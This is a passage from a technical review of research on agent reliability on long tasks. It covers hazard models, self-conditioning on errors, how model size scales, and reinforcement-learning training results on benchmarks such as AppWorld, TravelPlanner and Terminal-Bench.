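Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fits gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The difference is largest at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives about half a minute. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence.

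### Whether the hazard really falls

Ord warned in his original paper that a constant hazard can look like a falling one if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The second hour appears far less risky than the first because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length.

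*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem affects METR's curves in general. If the slope β of METR's curve is below 1, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data of the same kind would settle which.

Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in two attempts equals the chance of completing a two-hour task once, since both mean surviving two hours of the same risk. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so agents should complete two-hour tasks more often than they complete one-hour tasks twice in two attempts.

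Zhao applied the test to METR's records and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five models with horizons above 100 minutes pointed to a rising hazard. The newer release was less clear. The results for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way pointed to a rising hazard, but in a separate analysis that used only tasks METR had timed with people, none of the ten models' results did.

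These results depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, including that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. A two-hour task might be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task, which would produce the same pattern without any rise in hazard. For now, a constant hazard is a reasonable approximation near the 50% horizon but a poor guide to reliability above 90%.

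*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) ran the same tasks at several lengths with a range of models, for a total of 10,664 runs. Of three simple curves, one with a constant error rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. Task type affected how quickly success declined almost as much as the choice of model did.

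### A task where only length is difficult

Most long tasks also require knowledge and planning, so when a model fails, it is unclear whether length was the cause. Sinha and colleagues removed both requirements by giving each model the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99, and the plan was a sequence of words from that list. On every turn, the model received the next word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. For example, if the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

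The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model worked through 100 sequences and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

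Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the benefit of extra parameters showed no sign of shrinking over this range. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. The task required no knowledge beyond the list, so the usual explanation that large models do better because they know more does not apply here. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their mistakes came mainly from keeping a running total while doing both.

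Part of the measured difference may come from formatting. Qwen3-8B was especially prone to writing its addition inside the answer field, which the rules forbade and the researchers counted as a mistake. Having a smaller model answer each turn several times and taking the majority answer helped a little, but much less than using a larger model.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate as the sequences went on, contrary to the assumption of constant step accuracy. The cause might have been the growing context or the models' own earlier mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. They then checked whether the model added the right number to the total on turn 100, regardless of whether that total was correct.

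Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so a long context does some harm by itself. Larger models largely avoided this problem, and those with more than 200 billion total parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so after a series of wrong answers, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer.

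Self-conditioning makes it harder for an agent to recover from a mistake, because it lowers the agent's accuracy just when the agent needs it to find and repair the mistake. The recovery calculation assumed a steady 80%, but an agent that has already made several mistakes may do much worse. Self-conditioning does not shorten the step horizon as defined above, because that count ends at the first mistake.

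The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer, as they learned to do through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the correct answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors. Alternatively, thinking may have helped because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

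Simpler remedies were less reliable:

- When the researchers gave Gemma3 models written-out reasoning for every turn, the models still self-conditioned. The reasoning in their histories was artificial, however, which makes this result harder to interpret.
- Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
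- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a software agent may need a detail from a hundred turns ago.

The result on thinking is encouraging for small models because training fixed a weakness that hundreds of billions of extra parameters had not. But larger thinking models still lasted longer when they had to add ten numbers per turn.

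There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated how often the agent kept building on its earlier mistakes. It did so in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools. These are rough estimates, because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step was wrong.

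Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With thinking, the models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps in a single turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
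| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step under the step-horizon formula. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table. The table also cannot show how much size contributed, because the companies behind the top four models do not disclose their sizes. Finally, the test has models add numbers without tools, whereas a sensible agent with access to a shell would use it for the addition.

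### What ten times the parameters buys

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures the effect of model size. In the main test, a model must rearrange up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The length of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a model's horizon is the length at which it solves half the puzzles. Unlike in the running-sum task, the model has to find the moves as well as keep track of them, so these horizons also reflect its ability to plan.

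Their theory replaces the constant error rate with one that grows at every step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + c · d

Here d is the number of steps so far, ε₀ is the initial error rate, and c is the amount it grows per step. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they estimate that the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. This gives a horizon of 22 steps, compared with 35 if the rate stayed at 2%. For a 95% success rate, the horizon is about two steps. A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and they attribute the rising error rate to attention becoming more spread out as the model's reasoning gets longer. In their measurements, accuracy and this spreading are correlated, but both change with depth, so one need not cause the other.

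Among the open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B had a horizon of 19 steps and Llama-3.1-8B had 20. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B both reached 28. A formula in which the horizon grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.16 fits these results well. Under this formula, a model with ten times the parameters has a horizon about 1.45 times as long. Doubling the horizon would take about 76 times the parameters.

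The fit uses only four models, which fall into two groups of similar size. Guo and colleagues emphasise a different formula, in which the horizon grows with the square root of the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token), but they acknowledge that the parameter formula fits at least as well. Larger models are usually wider and have more layers, so these results cannot show whether the parameter count or some feature of the architecture sets the limit.

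The estimate by Fogelson and colleagues implies a somewhat larger benefit. Standard practice is to increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the compute. By their estimate, this would roughly double the step horizon. Both figures are well below the fivefold gain from repairing 80% of mistakes, although that gain was calculated, not measured in training.

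Other results from the puzzle also suggest that size is not decisive. OpenAI's o3-mini had the longest horizon of the twelve models, at 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3 at 29 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. Guo and colleagues think its way of reasoning probably explains its lead.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions, which raised its score on puzzles longer than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as support for a limit set by the architecture. But they tried this with only one model, and on ALFWorld, imitating ideal solutions worked much worse than reinforcement learning. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a small model could learn from its own attempts.

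A tool made far more difference than either size or fine-tuning. On puzzles longer than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved between 17% and 42% by themselves, and between 76% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 94% when they could call a program that finds the exact solution. This is the most a tool could help, because the program solves the whole puzzle and the model only has to describe the problem and copy out the answer. Smaller models still made more mistakes in those two steps. In ordinary software work, an agent has to recognise which parts of a task a program could handle and often write that program itself.

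## Training experiments that vary the model's size

The open-weight models that Guo and colleagues compared came from two developers and differed in much more than size. A cleaner method is to train several sizes of model from one family on the same tasks and give them the same test. Few groups have done this for agents, because each extra size requires paying for another training run. The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used a training procedure called STAR.

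### Three sizes on one travel task

The tasks come from TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A hard request might be for a seven-day trip for two people from Albuquerque to three cities in Texas on a $5,000 budget, without flights and in rooms that allow smoking. The agent looks up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, making one tool call per turn, and then writes a day-by-day plan. The plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement in the request and follows eight commonsense rules, such as never using the same restaurant twice.

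Wu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, first attempted 5,000 synthetic requests, and the three small models learned to imitate its 1,198 successful attempts. They then trained on 1,000 other requests using reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each model went through these requests five times and made eight attempts at each request every time, for a total of about 40,000 rollouts. The only difference in the data schedule favoured the smallest model, which went through the imitation examples six times instead of four.

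The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model planned successfully. The researchers tried four rewards, ranging from partial credit for each rule and requirement met to credit only for complete success.

| Stage | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, dense reward (partial credit throughout) | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
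| Same, credit only for whole groups of rules | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Same, all-or-nothing reward | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Same, staged reward (partial credit first, all-or-nothing last) | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Before training, models of all three sizes did equally badly at this task, so comparing untrained models would have suggested that size made no difference. Differences appeared after fine-tuning. With the best reward for each size, reinforcement learning then multiplied the odds of success by about seven in all three models, so the 7-billion-parameter model's odds remained roughly three times those of the smallest model. The fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model easily outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned, but did much worse than one that had also been through reinforcement learning.

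Most of the gap between the smallest and largest models came from the user's own requirements. With the dense reward, 72% of the smallest model's plans followed all the commonsense rules, compared with 87% of the largest model's. Only 33% of the smallest model's plans met all the user's requirements, compared with 67% of the largest model's. One requirement is to stay within a budget, which means adding up the cost of the whole trip. Small models may find this hard for the same reason they struggled to keep a running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, although nobody has tested this.

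Some of the gap could also come from the training itself. The models trained on equal data, but the GRPO runs took 368 GPU-hours for the largest model and 164 for the smallest. A variant called ARPO, which starts extra branches of a rollout at points where the model is uncertain, used the same reward and raised the smallest model's score from 30.1% to 37.5%, its best result in the study. ARPO lowered the largest model's score from 62.8% to 58.3%.

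Wu and colleagues found that the gaps between sizes widened during training, and they conclude that the small models had reached the limits of their capacity. One of their runs gives this some support. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on twice as many different requests, with the same number of updates, added less than a point. But their training used 40,000 rollouts, less than a sixth of the number Pu and colleagues used for their 14-billion-parameter model, so the small models may have improved further with longer training.

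### Rewards, transfer and the length of the task

The two smaller models did best with the staged reward, which gave partial credit during the first two passes through the requests, credited only whole groups of rules during the next two, and credited only complete success in the last. Wu and colleagues argue that small models succeed too rarely at first to learn from success alone, while the 7-billion-parameter model can use detailed feedback throughout training, so the later stages only hold it back.

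The starting point matters because it affects signal coverage. Given the models' success rates after fine-tuning, the formula puts the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure at 44% at most for the smallest model, compared with 83% for the largest. The 3-billion-parameter model reached only 25.9% when it trained on hard requests alone, compared with 49.9% when it trained on a mixture.

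The scores are weaker evidence for matching the reward to the model's size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the staged reward beat the all-or-nothing one by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test requests and a single result per setting. The largest model scored 5.8 points higher with dense rewards than with staged ones, which is harder to attribute to chance. All-or-nothing rewards came within 3.3 points of the best reward at every size, which is roughly consistent with Pu and colleagues' finding that partial credit did not help.

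Wu and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to other work by giving the models seven sets of factual questions and a tool for searching Wikipedia. Before training, the models answered an average of 8.6%, 13.4% and 18.1% correctly, in order of size. After training with the reward that transferred best for each model, they answered 25.6%, 35.0% and 42.9% correctly. This was slightly better than Search-R1, which trains models directly on such questions.

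Reinforcement learning on travel requests contributed most of this gain only in the smallest model. The largest had already reached 41.9% on question answering after imitating DeepSeek's travel plans. In both models, the reward that gave the best travel score transferred worst to question answering. The dense reward made the largest model the best travel planner but cut its question answering to 36.7%. The staged reward gave the smallest model its best travel score under GRPO but its worst question answering of the four rewards, at 16.9%.

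Although the paper's title describes these agents as "long-horizon", their tasks are only about ten turns long, judging by DeepSeek's successful examples. These average 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens, and even the hard requests took only 11.7 calls. By comparison, KLong's runs on research papers averaged 733 turns after fine-tuning.

The requests are also too similar in length to show directly how size affects the length of task a model can finish. If every turn carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, success rates of 34.9%, 49.9% and 62.8% on a ten-turn task correspond to step horizons of roughly 7, 10 and 15 turns. On this estimate, a model with nearly five times the parameters would finish tasks a little more than twice as long, a larger benefit than in Guo and colleagues' puzzles. The assumption is crude, however, because a plan can fail by exceeding its budget even if every tool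 call was sensible.

Wu and colleagues also report that their models beat the leading large ones. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, scored 11.8%, and DeepSeek's model scored 21.1% on a separate set of 180 requests, so even the smallest student model outscored its teacher. But the large models were only given a prompt, while the small ones were trained on more than 2,000 requests and learned from plans scored by the benchmark's own rules. This comparison of specialised small models with general large ones is useful to someone who needs the same job done many times, but it does not show that size is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train anything larger than 7 billion parameters.

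### Other tasks, up to 32 billion parameters

Three other groups have trained several sizes on the same tasks, each in a different way:

- Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Their Qwen3 models learned to handle conversations in which a user makes several requests, with an average of about 16 actions per conversation.
- Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Tool Is Enough*, used reinforcement learning alone, with no larger model to imitate. Their system, RepoNavigator, finds the functions in a program that a bug fix will have to change.
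- Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, used supervised fine-tuning alone. The team, at Apple, taught Qwen3.5 models to operate simulated apps by imitating a larger model, because reinforcement learning for every setting they wanted to compare would have cost too much.

The scores in the table are percentages, except RepoNavigator's, which are F1 scores. F1 is highest when the model names all the right functions and no wrong ones.

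| Group and test | Sizes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, BFCL conversations | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 16.8, 33.5, 41.3 | 28.4, 48.5, 49.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, MCP-Atlas (real tool servers) | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 1.0, 4.1, 5.2 | 3.1, 10.0, 13.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, finding functions | 7B, 14B, 32B | 16.2, 25.6, 27.1 | 27.5, 29.2, 34.1 |
| Szot and colleagues, harder AppWorld test | 4B, 9B, 27B | 14.7, 26.4, 61.5 | 66.4, 77.0, 81.5 |

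Xu and colleagues' 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models finished half a point apart on BFCL, but the larger model kept a clear lead on MCP-Atlas. When Szot and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models on their own, much larger set of examples, the smaller model scored 50.5% on BFCL and the larger one 55.6%. The near tie therefore seems to come from Xu and colleagues' particular training data rather than from a lack of benefit beyond 4 billion parameters.

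RepoNavigator's smallest model gained the most from training. It matched the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs used for the scores in the table. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set released after the Qwen2.5 models, it scored slightly lower than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 14.3 against 15.4, and the trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 20.7.

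The choice of training tasks may have helped the smallest model, so the comparison could understate the benefit of size. Zhang and colleagues dropped every task on which the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 16 attempts. That makes sense for training that model, but it also removed tasks that only the larger models could have learned from. Finding the right functions is also only part of repairing a bug. A separate repair procedure fixed 15.0% of the bugs when given the 14-billion-parameter model's answers after reinforcement learning, compared with 14.7% when given its answers from before.

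The gap between small and large models narrowed most in the Apple experiment. On the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, training shrank the gap between the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models from 47 points to 15, and the trained 4-billion-parameter model overtook the untrained 27-billion-parameter one. In the travel experiment, the gap in points grew. The results probably differ because Apple's largest model could already do most of the AppWorld tasks and had less room to improve, whereas all the travel models started from zero. Imitation may also narrow the gap, because every student model copies the same teacher.

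Better data helped Apple's small model more than its large one. Szot and colleagues trained two versions of each size on 32,768 tasks. One version's tasks had fewer distinct instructions but twice as many apps and more varied, more cluttered databases. Training on these tasks raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AppWorld score from 38.4% to 45.0%, but the 27-billion-parameter model's only from 73.8% to 74.1%. The examples are about 13,000 tokens each, not much longer than the travel ones.

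AgentFounder, a family of web-research agents, covers a wider range of sizes. It scored 20.4% at 1 billion parameters, 32.7% at 4 billion and 48.9% at 30 billion. These scores come from continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning to predict text that has been chosen to teach it how agents work, so they don't show what reinforcement learning can do at each size. Each doubling in size added about six points, compared with 11 to 15 in the travel experiment, so the gain from extra parameters on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

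### Why these results do not yet make a scaling law

A scaling law would predict how well a model of any size performs after a given amount of training. The closest attempt for agents is He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and their tasks included mathematics with a Python tool, software repair and work on websites. Their measure of failure is

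L = −log(success rate)

which is zero for a model that always succeeds. They treat L as a sum of separate parts, one of which depends on the number of parameters, N:

size part = K · N^(−0.30)

Here K is a constant, and the exponent has a margin of error of 0.04. Doubling the parameters would cut this part of L by about 19%, and multiplying them by ten would halve it. The other parts of L depend on the training data or stay fixed, so a larger model trained on poor data would still fail often.

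The exponent was estimated from three model sizes, and the largest is only 3.5 times the smallest. The curve has three adjustable numbers (a constant, an exponent and a fixed remainder), so it can pass through almost any three points that level off. He and colleagues did predict a success rate of 51.7% for a large run with the 14-billion-parameter model and measured 51.3%. But that run also changed the amounts of data and computing, so it does not test the effect of size by itself. They claim that the order of their data exponents is reliable, but not the exact values.

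Adding new training environments reduced failure fastest, followed by adding new tasks, while repeating attempts at the same tasks helped least. With ten times the budget, the recipe would use about 2.2 times as many environments and a model only 1.8 times as large. In two runs with the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same amount of computing, using a different mix of data changed the success rate by 14 points, about as much as doubling the parameters did in the travel experiment.

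The number of available tasks may explain why He and colleagues found little value in repeated attempts, while Pu and colleagues saw a large loss with smaller groups. He and colleagues had more than 10,000 tasks, and Pu and colleagues had 90. With so few tasks, more attempts at each one may be the only way to get enough successes.

In the mathematics experiments, additional environments did not help small models more than large ones. The exponent for new environments was 0.38 at 4 billion parameters, 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion. The differences are within the margins of error, but they give no reason to expect a small model to catch up with a larger one if both get the same additional environments.

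Szot and colleagues trained 849 models, but in only four sizes. They fitted a separate curve for each size, which predicts the effect of the training data well. The average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for runs that used up to 16 times as much compute as those in the fit. A formula that counted only training tasks had an error of 0.17. Neither formula can predict how a 1-billion-parameter model would perform.

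In these experiments, larger models nearly always outperformed smaller ones after the same training, across sizes from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. But each experiment tested only three or four sizes, which is too few to determine how performance changes between those sizes, let alone below the smallest.

How small a model can be and still learn depends heavily on the task. Training took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from no successful travel plans to about a third. Xu and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still failed 97% of the MCP-Atlas tasks after training. Szot and colleagues left their 2-billion-parameter model out of the final comparisons because it had done far worse than the others.

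There is hardly any evidence about agents with fewer than 1 billion parameters. One set of reinforcement learning experiments documents ways in which training fails in models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, but those models only generated text and had no tools. The failures may also be due to poorly chosen rewards or settings as much as to a lack of parameters. Finding the minimum size for even one kind of task would require testing many more sizes, with training tuned to each, on tasks of several different lengths.

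## Small models trained for one kind of long task

Experiments that compare several model sizes divide their training budget among them, so each model gets only modest training. Some groups have instead spent their whole budget on training one model for one kind of task. Their results cannot show what a larger model would have gained from the same training, but they give a better idea of how much training can improve a model of fixed size.

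### Learning to use apps from 72 tasks

In early 2025, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple got one of the first strong results by training Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps (*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*). A typical request is to pay two friends the money they asked for by text after a trip. The agent has to find the right people among the user's contacts, read their messages, work out a third of a $330 hotel bill and send the money. Hidden tests then check that the agent made the right changes and no others.

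The training method, LOOP, is closely related to GRPO and used groups of six rollouts. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, and it uses each batch of rollouts for several updates. The reward was the fraction of a task's tests that passed.

Training on only 72 tasks raised the model's success rate on Test-Normal, a set of 168 new tasks, from 39.2% to 71.3%. OpenAI's o1, presumably a much larger model, scored 61.9% without training on AppWorld. On Test-Challenge, which has 417 harder tasks and includes apps absent from training, the trained model scored 45.7%, up from 21.0% before training.

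In the transcripts, words such as "assuming" appeared about a thirtieth as often in the agent's reasoning after training. The agent also invented placeholder passwords less often, gave up after a failed call about a third as often, and consulted the apps' documentation 4.7 times per task, up from 3.0. Imitation training did not produce these changes. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on AppWorld's own solutions, its score fell to 6.2%, possibly for the same reason that imitating ideal solutions worked poorly on ALFWorld.

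There were only 72 tasks, but Chen and colleagues think the variety of the model's attempts kept it from memorising them. They ran the trained agent 100 times on one task, and 94 of its 98 successes used different sequences of calls.

### A better score from a smaller model

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues took first place on AppWorld's public leaderboard with Qwen3-14B, which has less than half as many parameters as Chen and colleagues' model. Before training, it solved 22.8% of Test-Normal with a limit of 50 turns, whereas Chen and colleagues' model started at 39.2%. The training procedure, CANOPY, was GRPO with groups of 32, all-or-nothing rewards and one update per batch. It took about 2,690 GPU-hours, roughly seven times as many as Wu and colleagues used for their largest travel agent.

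| Model and turn limit | Test-Normal (%) | Test-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained, 50 turns | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Trained, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| Trained, 100 turns, leaderboard run | 86.9 | 67.6 |

The leaderboard figures come from a single run and the others are averages of four runs, so 83.2% is the better estimate of the model's ability. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with three versions of the same request. In the leaderboard run, the agent completed all three versions in 80.4% of the Test-Normal scenarios but only 50.4% of the Test-Challenge ones. The task scores therefore make it look much more dependable with unfamiliar apps than it was.

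During training, the model was limited to 50 turns and 32,000 tokens per attempt. Raising these limits to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens for the test added 3.7 points on Test-Normal and 11.5 on Test-Challenge, mostly on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar apps. A developer can therefore save money by training on shorter attempts than the agent will later make. The longer runs also used a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random and may account for some of the gain.

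When Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one setting changed at a time, they also logged its entropy at the end of training, which measures how varied its choices still were.

| Change to the training | Test-Normal (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Partial credit in the reward | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Long and short rollouts weighted equally | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | 0.093 |
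| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |

Every version earned at least 93% of the available reward on the training tasks, so the versions differ mostly in how well their training carried over to new tasks. It generally carried over less well in versions with less varied behaviour. The exception is the run with groups of eight, which scored low although its behaviour stayed fairly varied. Its low score probably has another cause, such as too few informative groups or a quarter as many rollouts.

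Two of these findings conflict with those from Apple, where Chen and colleagues did slightly better with several updates per batch than with one, and slightly worse with a KL penalty than without it. Pu and colleagues caution that splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates and halved the number of rollouts used for each. Stale rollouts may therefore not explain the 17.4-point loss.

The reliability of the test server mattered about as much as the algorithm. Similar training runs stalled near 47% before the team repaired faults that silently corrupted the simulated apps, and reached 73% to 74% afterward. Scores from different groups may partly reflect how well each group's servers worked.

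The approach also worked on software repair, where Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks with groups of 16 and a limit of 80 turns. The model's average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a higher turn limit at test time. They excluded all of the benchmark's software projects from the training data.

SWE-bench Verified has flaws, however. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests affect scores both before and after training, so they cannot account for the 16.6-point gain. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because reinforcement learning might help a model use fixes it had already seen.

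### New ability or better odds?

Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the model already takes at least occasionally, so some researchers suspect that it makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models had k attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k.

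The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when both were given many attempts. The untrained models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

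Pu and colleagues disagree, at least for agents. Their trained model solved 86.9% of Test-Normal tasks in a single run, while the untrained model solved only 58.9% in at least one of four attempts. On Test-Challenge, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. They conclude that training added abilities that repeated sampling from the untrained model could not reach.

Four attempts are too few to support that conclusion, because Yue and colleagues' effect appears only with many attempts per task. More attempts would probably have helped. In Pu and colleagues' logs, groups in which all 32 attempts failed disappeared after about ten updates, so a model with little training could already solve nearly every training task occasionally. A better test would give the untrained model 32, 128 and perhaps 1,000 attempts at each test task, and check whether its score levels off below the trained model's.

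Apple's transcripts also fit Yue and colleagues' view. The untrained model already read documentation and sometimes persisted after errors, and training changed how often it did so.

On long tasks, though, raising the odds of an acceptable action can amount to adding a new ability. If a task takes 40 turns and any bad action ruins it, a model that chooses an acceptable action 80% of the time will finish about one attempt in 7,500. If training raises the 80% to 98%, the model will finish 45% of its attempts, even if it could have taken all the same actions before. Repeated sampling also helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest, which isn't possible once an agent has paid the wrong friend.

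### Longer tasks at the command line

AppWorld attempts averaged about 43 turns during CANOPY's training. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a command-line agent that can take more than 300 turns on a task. In one kind of task, the agent must search hundreds of past changes to a program for the one that broke it, fix the fault and prove that the fix works.

The agent, also called T1, is based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so it is not a small model. Three hundred turns is an extreme. T1 averaged 94 turns in one detailed evaluation and about 21 late in training.

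The team used PPO with a critic and made one attempt at each of 512 tasks per update. The reward was the number of automatic checks passed, divided by 20. The team counted checks instead of using the fraction passed because harder tasks had more checks. An agent that passes 10 of a hard task's 20 checks earns 0.5, more than the 0.2 it would earn for passing all four checks on an easy task.

Mixture-of-experts models have a problem that dense models do not. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the parameters, and small numerical differences between them can make the router pick different experts for the same token. The update then changes parameters that played no part in the agent's action. Yang, Shi and colleagues recorded the router's choices during each rollout and reused them in the update. They also trained on the exact tokens the model had produced, because converting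 its output to text and back can change them. Together these measures reduced the average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013.

The table gives results on three sets of tasks. Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench awards partial credit, so its column shows the average credit out of 100. The other columns show the percentage of tasks solved.

| Stage | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Terminal-Bench Hard (100 tasks) | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks) |
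|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.4 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 38.0 | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 4.3 on the long-horizon tasks, slightly less than supervised fine-tuning had added there. The two are scored differently, so the gains are hard to compare directly. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team ran in the same harness, scored well below T1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (51.5) and well above it on the long-horizon tasks (37.3), which also suggests that the training transferred poorly to longer work.

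The way the team collected rollouts may be part of the reason. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the software started about 560, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this removes many of the hardest and longest attempts, which an agent needs to learn from to handle long tasks.

T1 also learned to continue for longer, but it did not always make progress. In the detailed evaluation, it used three times as many turns as the fine-tuned model it started from. That model solved 30% of the hardest group of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and T1 solved 33%. On six tasks that it failed, T1 used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 on the same tasks. Sol had an advantage in this comparison because it had a larger context and could reason before acting.

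Poor memory can also raise the turn count. In one of the team's other training runs, a wrong setting made 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its full history fail. The agent repeated work it had already finished, and the average length of a task attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. A rising turn count may therefore mean either that an agent has learned to persist or that it has forgotten what it did.

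### A separate 3-billion-parameter model for each problem

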